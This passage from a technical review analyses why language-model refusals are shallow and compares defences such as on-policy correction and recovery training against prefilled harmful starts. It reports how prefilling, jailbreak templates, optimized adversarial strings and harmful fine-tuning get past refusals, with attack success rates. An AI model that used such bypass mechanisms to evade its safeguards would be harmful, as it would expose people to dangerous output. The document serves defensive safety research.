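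- **Conditional expected harm**, hₜ = E[Harm(y) | y₁, …, yₜ], is the average harm of the finished response if the model continues from its first t tokens.
- **The innovation**, Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, is the change in expected harm when the model writes token t.
- **Harm information**, Iₜ = E[Δₜ²], is the average squared innovation.

The innovations average to zero because hₜ₋₁ is already an average over every possible token t. The values of Iₜ add up to the variance of the harm score, so harm information divides the uncertainty about harm among the positions.

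Suppose responses have two tokens. The model opens with a refusal with probability 0.9, which makes the response harmless. Otherwise it opens by complying, and the second token rescues the response with probability 0.2. Expected harm is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 before the first token, 0 after a refusal and 0.8 after a compliant opening. The harm information is then:

I₁ = 0.9 × (0 − 0.08)² + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.08)² = 0.0576

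I₂ = 0.1 × [0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)²] = 0.016

The first token accounts for 78 percent of the total. If the model opens with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time, I₂ falls to 0.00016.

To get from here to the gradient, Young starts with a standard identity from reinforcement learning. The gradient of expected harm is the average of the harm score times Σₜ ∇log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. The harm score equals its average plus all the innovations, so the product splits into terms that each pair one innovation with one token's ∇log P:

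1. The average harm is a constant, and ∇log P averages to zero, so their product drops out.
2. An innovation from an earlier token is already fixed when the model picks token t, so it also acts as a constant and drops out.
3. An innovation from a later token averages to zero given everything up to token t, so it drops out too.
4. Only the innovation at token t remains.

The result is:

∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

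The covariance at position t is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest k for which the first k tokens determine the harm score, or equivalently, the smallest k for which Iₜ is zero at every later position. Tokens beyond the horizon contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, while the contribution of a position t within it is at most proportional to √Iₜ.

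In the two-token example, a small increase in the first token's refusal logit lowers expected harm at a rate of 0.072, compared with 0.016 for the same increase in the second token's rescue logit. When 99.9 percent of responses open with a refusal, these rates fall to about 0.0008 and 0.00016. The model still rescues only 20 percent of its compliant openings, but training now improves that percentage 100 times more slowly.

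### Does the opening really settle the outcome?

The harm information at a position can be small because the model rarely reaches the prefixes where the token could matter, or because the token wouldn't change the outcome even at those prefixes. The table shows the effect of varying each of the example's two probabilities separately.

| Probability of a compliant opening | Probability of a rescue | I₁ | I₂ |
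|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0576 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0882 | 0.00099 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.00064 | 0.00016 |

In the first row, the second token carries more harm information than the first. The rows share the same harm score and differ only in the model's behavior. Young defines hₜ using the model's own continuations, so never recovering from a compliant opening gives a model a harm horizon of one token. Using that horizon to explain the failure to recover would be circular. The calculation does show why the failure can persist, since a model that almost never recovers almost never samples a recovery that training could reward.

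The zero-gradient result holds exactly only when no continuation could change the outcome. Because a language model gives practically every token some probability, the response must already have done its harm, for example by stating the dangerous information in full. A few words of agreement aren't enough. In Qi and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B-Chat still gave a harmless answer 58 percent of the time after five harmful tokens. Unless the model always complied with the same 42 percent of requests and never with the others, the outcome was still undecided for at least some of them.

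Young also concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well the optimization works. This is true beyond the harm horizon, but not in the two-token example. The distribution that minimizes Young's objective exactly is known:

P*(y) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(−λ × Harm(y))

If the base model recovers from a compliant opening with probability 0.2 and λ is 3, the best possible model recovers with probability 0.83. The rarity of compliant openings doesn't affect this figure, because the harm and the KL penalty after such an opening are both weighted by how often it occurs. A perfect optimizer would therefore learn to recover, but a real training run may stop long before that because the gradient toward recovery is so small.

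Young's account of the KL curve has a similar gap. Young proves that, for small λ, the divergence between the aligned and base models at position t is at most proportional to λ²Iₜ, and compares this with Qi and colleagues' finding that the divergence fades after the first tokens. But Young averages over prefixes sampled from the model itself, while Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers from another model. In the example, raising the rescue probability from 0.2 to 0.83 produces a divergence of 0.93 after a compliant opening. If only one response in a thousand opens that way, the average at that position is about 0.0009. The average can therefore be low even if training greatly changes what the model does after a harmful start, so Young's bound doesn't explain why Qi and colleagues found so little change there.

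### Incomplete learning at later positions

Bach and colleagues describe shallow refusals as a result of unfinished training and give two reasons why later positions learn less. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilute the gradient. Early tokens also influence all later predictions, so the weights that affect early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss. The version published in March 2026, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, still claims that the training signal weakens at later positions.

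Neither reason fits transformers well. A prediction at token 100 passes through the same number of layers as a prediction at token 1, and attention connects it directly to every earlier token. Long chains of dependency are a problem for recurrent networks, which pass information along one token at a time. A transformer also has no separate weights for early positions. Lyu and colleagues found that base models predict the later tokens of refusals and harmful answers much better than the first few, whereas they should predict later tokens badly if next-token training always neglected them.

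Bach and colleagues also bring in compounding error. Their formula for the accumulated error at position t is:

Error(t) = Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₜ₎ KLᵢ × Influence(i → t)

KLᵢ is the aligned model's divergence from the base model at position i, and the influence term measures how strongly position i affects the prediction at t. Safety training is supposed to make the model diverge from its base, yet the formula counts that divergence as error. A model with no safety training would have zero divergence everywhere, and so no accumulated error. The formula measures how much early changes can affect later predictions, but it is a poor measure of mistakes.

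They define a gradient size for each position, but the evidence they present comes from models that have already finished training. On HEx-PHI requests, the divergence of an aligned Llama 3.1 model from its base fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. They also counted "base-favored tokens", the vocabulary entries to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does:

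| Position in the response | Harmful request with a harmful start | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| After about 15 tokens | 35 | 25 |

Bach and colleagues read the later counts as preferences that safety training failed to remove. But a token is base-favored when the aligned model gives it a lower probability than the base model does, so the counts could equally reflect changes made by training. Two identical models would have no such tokens. The most frequent ones were punctuation, formatting and common words, from which we can learn little about refusal. The counts also compare the base version of Llama 3.1 with the aligned version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

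Their most informative experiment didn't change the model's weights. During generation with the aligned Llama 3.1 model, they lowered the logit of each token that the base model favored more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. Exaggerating the effects of training in this way reduced the ASR after four harmful starting tokens from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, while most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two points. Something in the difference between the models could therefore prevent harmful answers when amplified, though it was too weak to do so in ordinary generation.

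Four tokens is still near the start of a response, so the experiment doesn't show that the same information is present 100 tokens in. The intervention was also drastic, raising the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10. A useless answer would count as a success for the defense, just as a refusal would.

Bach and colleagues then built a similar penalty into training, using harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the ASR for prefilled starts fell from 23.0 to 0.5 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. This is some evidence that later predictions can change when the loss targets them directly. It doesn't show that a decaying gradient kept them from changing before, because the penalty would add a training signal for later tokens whatever the original cause.

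### From late refusal tokens to harmful starts

Even if late refusal tokens do produce small gradients, this may have little to do with prefilling, because supervised refusal training has no loss terms partway through a harmful answer. If the training refusals had endings that the base model couldn't predict, their late tokens would produce large gradients, and training would change the model's predictions late in a refusal. But the model would learn how to finish those refusals, and could still comply after a harmful start.

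The softmax step in Lyu and colleagues' proof applies more widely, because it limits how much any change in the weights can affect a near-certain prediction, including one in the middle of a harmful answer. In the example at the start of this section, increasing the refusal logit by 4.7 raised the probability of refusal from 0.001 to about 0.10. If that probability had started at one in a billion, the same increase would have raised it only to about one in nine million. Near-certainty could therefore keep refusals from spreading to later parts of the response. But as noted earlier, disclaimers often stay among the most probable next tokens under attack, which suggests that many models are not that certain.

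Another possibility is that training ties refusal to the beginning of a turn. A transformer's context indicates whether a response has just begun, so the same weights can produce a strong refusal at the start and almost none later. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which opening a new turn in the middle of a harmful answer often restored the refusal. Shared weights would then allow refusal to spread to later tokens but not guarantee it.

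Young's main result on KL divergence treats each position as if it had its own parameters, so a position with no harm information stays as it was in the base model. In an appendix, Young considers shared weights, where the gradients from all positions add up to one change that affects predictions everywhere. Young calls the effect on positions without harm information incidental and proves that it is uncorrelated with expected harm. Beyond the harm horizon, this follows from the definition because expected harm doesn't vary there, so it can't be correlated with anything.

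Young makes the testable prediction from this analysis that an aligned model should differ from its base model at late positions but should be no more likely than the base model to refuse after a harmful prefix. Bach and colleagues' results fit the first part of this prediction, since they measured a later divergence of 0.5 and found that punctuation and formatting were prominent among the base-favored tokens.

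The second half looks doubtful, at least near the start of a response. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary refusal training protected Llama3.1-8B considerably against a compliant start, and Gemma2-2B a little, although the refusals in the training data contained no such starts. Bach and colleagues also cut the ASR after four harmful tokens by amplifying differences that were already there. Both results suggest that training at the first token changes later behavior in ways that matter for safety, though by very different amounts in different models. But Pang and colleagues used supervised training and only one short sentence as the compliant start, so their result doesn't directly test Young's prediction about RLHF beyond the harm horizon.

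### Models that assess a request before answering

If training changes a model mainly where it decides whether to comply, then moving that decision to another part of the response should move the change there too. Some developers now train models to assess a request before they answer it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAVeR²* with reasoning models of up to 671 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on example responses that assess the request, identify and explain any harmful intent, refuse, and then offer something safer. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the safety assessment, the harmlessness of the whole response, agreement between reasoning and answer, and useful advice.

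Before training, the largest model, DeepSeek-R1, gave safe final answers to 94.6 percent of the requests in one benchmark, and training raised this to 98.8 percent. Its score for the safety reasoning behind those answers rose much more, from 38.0 to 73.0. These scores are for whole responses, so they don't show which tokens changed most.

*ShallowDefend* measures how much training changed a model at each position in its response. The model writes an assessment, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, then the reply. When the trained model and the same chat model before this training are given the same instructions, the divergence between them spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. If the training signal simply weakened with position, as Bach and colleagues propose, the first words of the assessment should have changed most. Young's account predicts the observed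 pattern, because the reward depends on the decision. So does Lyu and colleagues', as long as the decision is uncertain and the reply that follows is easy to predict.

The profile is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither model was reading or continuing a real assessment where the curve peaks. To score both models on identical text, the researchers used an ordinary reply that the chat model had written without the new instructions, and that reply contains no assessment or decision. They took the position of the decision from the trained model's own responses and marked it on the curve. The peak therefore shows only that the models' predictions differed most at about the place where a decision would normally come.

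Other experiments used 104 harmful final turns from conversations, in the intended format. When a standard text ending in REFUSE replaced the assessment and decision, even the untrained models always replied safely. Ending the text in COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe. The trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, and one trained version of Llama replied about as safely as when it made its own decision.

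That version is a useful test of the harm horizon because its reward came from a simple rule. On a harmful conversation, the model earned the reward if it wrote REFUSE followed by any reply, whatever the content. The horizon for this reward therefore lay very close to the decision. Yet training made the replies safer, even after a decision to comply. This shows that changes beyond the horizon can matter for actual harm, though it doesn't contradict Young's proof, which concerns harm as measured by the reward. The researchers also let training adjust the reply tokens. Under Young's formula those adjustments should average out to almost nothing, but part of the effect might still come from them.

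In another test, the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the opening tokens of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few tokens. The trained Llama models lost theirs gradually, while the trained Qwen3 models did only slightly better than the untrained ones, and no better when the supplied opening was longer. Pang and colleagues' Llama and Gemma models differed in a similar way, so the model seems to strongly affect how far refusal spreads beyond the tokens that training targets.

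## Does correcting a model on its own outputs protect it against prefilled starts?

If refusals fail because the model never trained on harmful starts, one possible remedy is DAgger, in which a teacher corrects what the model itself writes. Several groups have tried versions of this on language models since late 2025. Whether it should help against prefilled starts depends on how often the model writes harmful starts itself.

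### What the theory predicts

As with RLHF, a model that already refuses seldom writes the harmful starts it could learn to recover from. If it opens with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time, a teacher can show it how to recover from a harmful start in only about 10 of 10,000 responses, but can correct the first token in all of them. On-policy correction should therefore make the model's own harmful starts rarer but help much less when someone else supplies the start, especially if it is unlike those ten.

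The prediction changes if the training data include responses from before the model learned to refuse. DAgger keeps the states from every earlier round. Suppose it begins with a model that opens harmfully 60 percent of the time and collects 10,000 responses per round:

| Round | Responses that open harmfully | Harmful starts in this round | Harmful starts kept so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
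| 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 7,100 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 10 | 7,110 |

DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds, so in the fourth round 18 percent of the responses it trains on open harmfully, compared with 0.1 percent for a method that uses only the latest batch. With the latter method, the early rounds may still have a lasting effect on the model's weights, but later training can overwrite it. If the model already refuses 99.9 percent of the time when training begins, keeping old data doesn't help, because even the early batches contain hardly any harmful starts.

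The teacher must also be able to recover from a harmful start. A human expert who took over a half-written harmful answer could stop. But in most of the safety experiments below, the teacher is a copy of the model in training, and its refusals may be shallow. In the two-branch model described earlier, a 5 percent chance of returning to refusal at each token left 7.7 percent of harmful starts still harmful after 50 tokens. A student that perfectly copied a teacher with only a 0.1 percent chance would leave 95 percent still harmful, no matter how many harmful starts the teacher corrected.

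### Agents that fix software

The theory fits best when the model's own mistakes cause its later errors. A software agent fixes a bug over dozens of turns, each consisting of a command from the model and a reply from the computer. If the agent starts by searching the wrong file, it has to continue from there, and demonstrations by a stronger model may contain few such mistakes. The agent writes its early turns itself, and it can usually undo a bad edit.

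In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student model begin each task and a stronger expert take over at a random turn, up to the 30th. They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns. In one run, the student failed to find the bug for 29 turns before the expert took over and fixed it.

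Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2 percent of the 500 real bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Training on 961 of these handovers and 961 ordinary demonstrations raised this to 39.0 percent, which is 23 more bugs than it solved after training on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations. When the researchers also trained the student on its own turns, it solved only 31.8 percent. The student benefited from training on the expert's actions in situations the student had reached, but not from imitating its own actions there, even in runs that ended well.

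Lauffer and colleagues also compared the histories of student and expert runs. The histories diverged sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30, then more slowly, even though the students had trained on expert demonstrations. The researchers note that their method doesn't inherit DAgger's guarantee, because the expert writes part of the history.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. Whichever one acts, the student trains on what the teacher would have done at that turn. Each update appears to use only the latest batch of data, whereas the original DAgger keeps all batches. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding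 model. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (student acts alone, teacher scores each token) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student begins, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

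The smaller student solved about 20 more tasks when trained on the DAgger-style mixture than with plain fine-tuning, and the larger one solved about 30 more. The methods also filter runs differently, so the scores alone don't prove that training on the student's own states caused the improvement. But Li and colleagues measured the 4B student's KL divergence from the teacher in states the student had reached by itself. With plain fine-tuning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126. With the DAgger-style mixture, it stayed near 0.10, as expected if training on those states keeps the student close to the teacher in them.

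On-policy distillation started slowly, solving 13 percent of a 100-task subset after 3,000 training samples, compared with 20 percent for the mixture. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students' early runs, which often fail so badly that the teacher can only comment on situations the student can't recover from. Refusal training has the opposite problem, because an aligned model starts harmful responses too rarely for the teacher to correct them.

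### Self-distillation and a prefilling test

One safety result seems at first to contradict the prediction. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models on their own responses. After training, prefilling failed against two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on all 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench.

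The method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher and gives it an extra instruction. For a harmful request, the instruction identifies the request as harmful and permits only a refusal. For a harmless one, the instruction is to help. The student receives only the request and writes a response. At every token of that response, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

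Before correction, the models' refusal rates were far below 99.9 percent. Without a prefilled start, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 35.7 percent of HarmBench requests, Qwen3-1.7B to 63.0 percent, and the other three to between 71 and 88 percent. At Qwen3-1.7B's rate, the first 10,000 responses to harmful requests would include about 6,300 harmful answers for the teacher to correct.

The quality of the teacher made a large difference. Before training, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, a weak instruction worked for 11 percent of requests, and a student trained with it still answered 73 percent of HarmBench requests harmfully. The instruction they chose worked for 77.5 percent, and the student trained with it answered about 5 percent of HarmBench requests harmfully.

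In this check, the teacher starts from an empty response, so the result doesn't show whether it can turn back from a harmful answer. A separate measurement on 500 responses by Qwen3-0.6B gives some reason to doubt that it can. The instructed teacher's predictions differed from the untrained model's mainly in the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about the 30th. Small differences can still add up over a long response, but the teacher probably has less to correct in the later tokens.

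The prefilling test was mild. For every request, it started the model's reasoning with the same generic nine-word sentence of agreement, which contained nothing harmful. The model could then write up to 16,384 tokens, and the judge read only the visible answer, which comes after the reasoning. The model therefore still chose the first word of that answer, where even a shallow refusal can work. Starting the visible answer with 25 harmful tokens, for example, would be a more direct test.

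The table shows the attack success rates, with three responses per request. ThinkSafe, the main baseline, uses fixed training texts. The starting model writes responses under an instruction to refuse, a filter removes the unsafe ones, and the model then trains on the rest by teacher forcing.

| Model | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
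| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

ThinkSafe pairs harmful requests only with safe responses, yet it achieves 70 to 98 percent of OPSA's reduction in harmful answers, depending on the model. On Qwen3-8B, the two methods differ by one harmful answer out of 477. Most of the protection in this test therefore doesn't require correcting the model's own harmful answers.

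OPSA's remaining advantage is clearest on DeepSeek's two R1-Distill models. This advantage could come from the student's own prefixes, but OPSA and ThinkSafe also differ in other ways. OPSA learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while ThinkSafe learns only from the token in the text. OPSA also collects new responses throughout training.

The results also don't show how much the supplied sentence weakened the models, because the comparison of attacks doesn't include the same requests without the sentence. The main test left the sentence out but used a different judge, so Qwen3-1.7B's rate before training in that test (63.0 percent) isn't comparable with its rate with the sentence (37.3 percent). Some of the protection may also come from a greater tendency to refuse any request, harmful or not. After OPSA, Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8 percent of the harmless requests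 in one benchmark, compared with 7.6 percent after ThinkSafe and none before training.

OPSA had mixed results against other attacks. In one, a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. This worked more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models, including Qwen3-8B (12.8 compared with 8.6 percent). Fu and colleagues also tried 113 human-written jailbreak templates, three times each. Only 12.6 percent of these attempts worked against Qwen3-1.7B after OPSA, but at least one worked for every request.

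### On-policy safety training without prefilled starts

Three other studies train models on their own responses to make them safer. Their main experiments don't measure attack success after prefilled starts, but they are relevant to the two conditions.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trained models that already refused most harmful requests, with average attack success rates between 2.9 and 5.3 percent. The training used 100 harmful requests, with eight responses sampled for each. If the models gave harmful answers as often on these as on the test requests, the first 800 responses contained about 23 to 42 harmful answers. The average attack success rate fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent for Llama-3-8B, which was trained at a tenth of the learning rate. The Qwen result fits the prediction that on-policy correction reduces the errors a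 model makes on its own. These tests can't show what either model would do after a prefilled start.

The teacher in *SafeSteer* is the starting model with a fixed vector associated with refusal added to its activations at every token. It gave harmful answers to almost none of the test requests, while teachers given only an instruction did so for up to 4.5 percent. Because the vector is added throughout the response, this teacher might also be better at refusing partway through a response.

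A failed variant gives some reason for caution. The method trains on only 50 tokens, chosen because the vector makes them more probable. It normally selects them from refusals written by the teacher. When the researchers instead used Llama-3-8B's ordinary answers to harmless requests, the selected tokens were mostly line breaks, and the attack success rate against the trained model rose from 1 to 75 percent on one benchmark.

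*SafeSteer* attributes the failure to Llama-3-8B's shallow refusals. But the selection depends on which tokens the vector favors, so the teacher may also have been unlikely to refuse once a helpful answer had begun. The evidence for this is weak, because the requests were harmless and the method ranks tokens by a ratio of probabilities, which can put very rare tokens at the top. Having the teacher continue half-written harmful answers would test this explanation directly.

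Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, gave the teacher a plain harmful request, which it refused. They gave the student the same request disguised as a jailbreak, such as a scene for a film. The student answered, and training moved its probabilities closer to the teacher's. An offline version instead trained the student on refusals the teacher had written in advance.

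Before training, a fixed set of jailbreaks worked on 32 to 38 percent of requests, so the students wrote many harmful answers for the teacher to correct. After training, the rates were at most 1 percent for the on-policy version and 4 percent for the offline one. Against an attacker trained on each defended model, the rate stayed near 1 percent for the on-policy version. For the offline version, the paper's abstract gives a rate of 13 percent, but its results give 5 percent.

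The jailbreaks change the request but don't prefill the response, so they don't test whether a model can recover from a harmful start. On-policy and offline training also differed in more than the source of the prefixes. For the Qwen models, on-policy training used eight responses per request in each pass, more passes, and a tenth of the offline learning rate. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, offline training reduced the model's accuracy on three general benchmarks to below 10 percent.

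In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of where the prefixes come from. They distilled a teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, into SmolLM2-1.7B, a student of the same size with ordinary pretraining, using either the teacher's responses or the student's own. The teacher had learned safety during pretraining, from web text in which earlier researchers had rewritten harmful passages as safe explanations, refusals or educational articles. Shang, Zhang and colleagues also tried an ordinary safety-trained teacher. They then fine-tuned each student on grade-school mathematics, which can accidentally weaken refusals.

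| Teacher | Who wrote the prefixes | ASR before mathematics training | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary safety training only) | – | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary safety-trained model | Student | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| SafeLM-1.7B | Teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SafeLM-1.7B | Student | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Training on the student's own responses helped only with the safety-pretrained teacher, which supports the idea that on-policy correction depends on what the teacher can contribute. With that teacher, the student's prefixes gave much better results than the teacher's. However, Shang and colleagues also reversed the direction of the KL divergence when they changed the source of the prefixes, so either change could explain the improvement. The loss mainly penalized the student for favoring tokens that the teacher didn't when the prefixes came from the student, and for missing tokens that the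 teacher favored when they came from the teacher.

The attack success rates here measure resistance to later fine-tuning. Since ordinary fine-tuning mostly disturbs the opening of a response, making the opening more resistant might be enough to produce the result in the last row. Shang and colleagues did take one measurement further into harmful text. They let the untrained student continue harmful prompts and looked at the positions where it had written certain harmful words. On-policy training lowered the probability of those words much more than off-policy training did. But they show only five words, chosen because both the on-policy student and the teacher strongly suppressed them. A model can also avoid one harmful word and still continue the harmful answer.

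### A comparison that could decide

OPSA's zeros don't contradict the prediction, because the models complied often at first, so the teacher had many harmful answers to correct. This resembles the first rounds of DAgger, although OPSA doesn't keep the early responses. We don't know how well OPSA's teacher could recover, but the test required little recovery because the prefilled start was short and the model could still refuse in the visible answer.

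ThinkSafe's results are harder to explain by coverage alone. The theory allows them because it doesn't specify how a network behaves in states it hasn't visited, but the protection must come at least partly from generalization, as in Pang and colleagues' experiment, where ordinary refusals protected Llama3.1-8B considerably. Some of the safe reasoning in ThinkSafe's training texts may also begin by considering how to help and then turn to refusal, which would make the supplied sentence less unfamiliar than it seems.

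A better test would start with a model that refuses nearly every direct request but often complies after a harmful start. Each version would use the same teacher, loss, requests and number of training tokens, and only the source of the prefixes would change. The researchers would then measure the model's own slips, as well as its responses to harmful starts of several lengths in the visible answer. Compounding-error theory, together with the argument about missing coverage, predicts roughly this:

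| Source of the prefixes | The model's own slips | Compliance after harmful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals written by the teacher | Somewhat fewer | Little change |
| The current model's responses | Fewest | Little change |
| The current model's responses, plus some from before it learned to refuse | Few | Clearly lower, if the teacher can recover |

None of the four safety studies makes this comparison, although Shang and colleagues come close. If training on the current model's responses alone protected as well against long harmful starts as training on the mixture with older responses, nearly all of that protection would have to come from generalization, because the training data would contain almost no harmful starts.

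## Does training a model to recover from harmful starts work?

DAgger corrects a learner in the states it reaches by itself, but an aligned model seldom writes a harmful start by itself. A trainer can instead put harmful starts in the training data and follow each with a refusal, so that the model learns to recover from them. Several groups have tried this since 2024, and it worked well when they tested it with prefilled starts similar to those in training.

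### The trainer chooses the prefixes

The theorems about compounding error use an average over the states a learner visits, and a rare state contributes little to that average. Recovery training gives harmful starts more weight. If half of the safety examples begin with a harmful start and the trained model fails on 2 percent of all safety examples, it fails on at most 4 percent of those with a harmful start. This limit is informative about an attacker's starts only if they resemble the trainer's.

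DART (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a similar method from robotics, adds random disturbances to a supervisor's controls during a demonstration. The supervisor has to correct for them, so the demonstrations show the robot how to recover. In a grasping task with human supervisors, this improved performance by 62 percent on average over behavior cloning. It is also safer than letting a half-trained robot act, as DAgger does. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, the disturbances reduced the supervisor's reward by 5 percent during training, while the policies DAgger ran earned 80 percent less than the supervisor.

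DART adjusts its disturbances to match the mistakes the trained robot will probably make, whereas harmful starts imitate an attacker. Laskey and colleagues point out that disturbances don't help a robot that has enough data and can copy the expert perfectly. Recovery training could help even a model that copies its expert perfectly, because an attacker can put the model in states the expert never visits.

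### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built 256 triplets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy without working safety training wrote the harmful answers. Each time a triplet comes up in training, they randomly pick a length k. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and the refusal follows the first k tokens of the harmful answer. For the bakery's chatbot, a recovery example might read "Cream the butter with the I can't share that recipe."

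The training also includes harmless instructions from a public dataset, Alpaca, with answers by the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. These act as an anchor that keeps the model's ordinary answers from changing. The full loss is:

Loss = 0.2 × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

Here x′ and y′ are a harmless instruction and its answer. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the loss doesn't reward the model for writing them.

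The training went through the triplets ten times, so the model was trained on about 1,280 harmful starts, or roughly 13 of each length. Before training, the attack success rate was 42 to 57 percent. Afterwards, it was 2.8 percent with 5 harmful tokens supplied, 2.9 percent with 10, 3.4 percent with 20 and 4.5 percent with 40. The model's predictions late in a harmful answer also differed much more from the base model's than they had before. Such a large effect from so few examples suggests that the model could already write a suitable refusal and mainly had to learn when to do so.

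All four lengths lie between 1 and 100, as in training. The test is otherwise a fair one of generalization, because the requests were new and a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote the harmful answers. However, the scoring is lenient. The judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as a successful attack, so a response that gives away some harmful detail before it stops might not count.

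The same training also reduced the success of attacks that don't supply a start:

| Attack | Harmful requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string added to the request | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized string added to the request | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Many sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

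The optimized strings still work much more often than prefilled starts. If the strings only made the model begin with agreement, a model that recovers from harmful starts should resist them about as well as it resists prefilled starts. The string stays in the request while the model writes the rest of its response, so it could also interfere with recovery.

Recovery examples made the refusals somewhat harder to remove by later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the ASR of the model trained on these examples to only 2.1 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for the original model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers still raised it to 55.2 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for the original.

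Qi and colleagues had to train a model that Meta had already aligned on the recovery examples, because Meta's training data aren't public. They call this approach inherently suboptimal and would prefer to include the examples in the original safety training.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young offers a theory of why such training should work. It adds a new term to the objective from the earlier analysis, which weighed expected harm against KL divergence from the base model. A set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", marks the beginning of a refusal. The new term penalizes the model at each position of a harmful prefix for the probability that its next token is not one of these:

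μ × E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − P(recovery token | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) ]

The average is over harmful prefixes that the trainer chooses. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can weaken it at later positions.

Beyond the harm horizon, the harm term has no effect, so only the penalty and the KL divergence matter. The best distribution then multiplies the base model's probability for each recovery token by e^β, where β = μγᵗ⁻¹, and rescales everything to add up to 1. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), this is simply an addition:

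log-odds of recovery = log-odds in the base model + β

Suppose the base model writes a recovery token with probability 0.001 and β is 7. The odds rise from 1 in 999 by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,097, to 1.1 to 1. The probability becomes 0.52. The KL divergence at that position is:

7 × 0.523 − log(0.999 + 0.001 × 1,097) ≈ 2.9 nats

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) If the same numbers hold at every token, the chance that the model hasn't started to recover after five tokens is 0.477⁵, or about 2.5 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the base model.

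The result depends on several assumptions. The base model must give recovery tokens a reasonable probability. If that probability is one in a million, a β of 7 raises it only to about 0.1 percent, and reaching 0.52 takes a β of about 14. The prefixes used in training must also cover the ones an attacker uses. The theorem assumes training can set the distribution after each prefix separately, but the shared weights of a real network prevent this. And a recovery token doesn't guarantee a recovery, since a model can write "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful answer.

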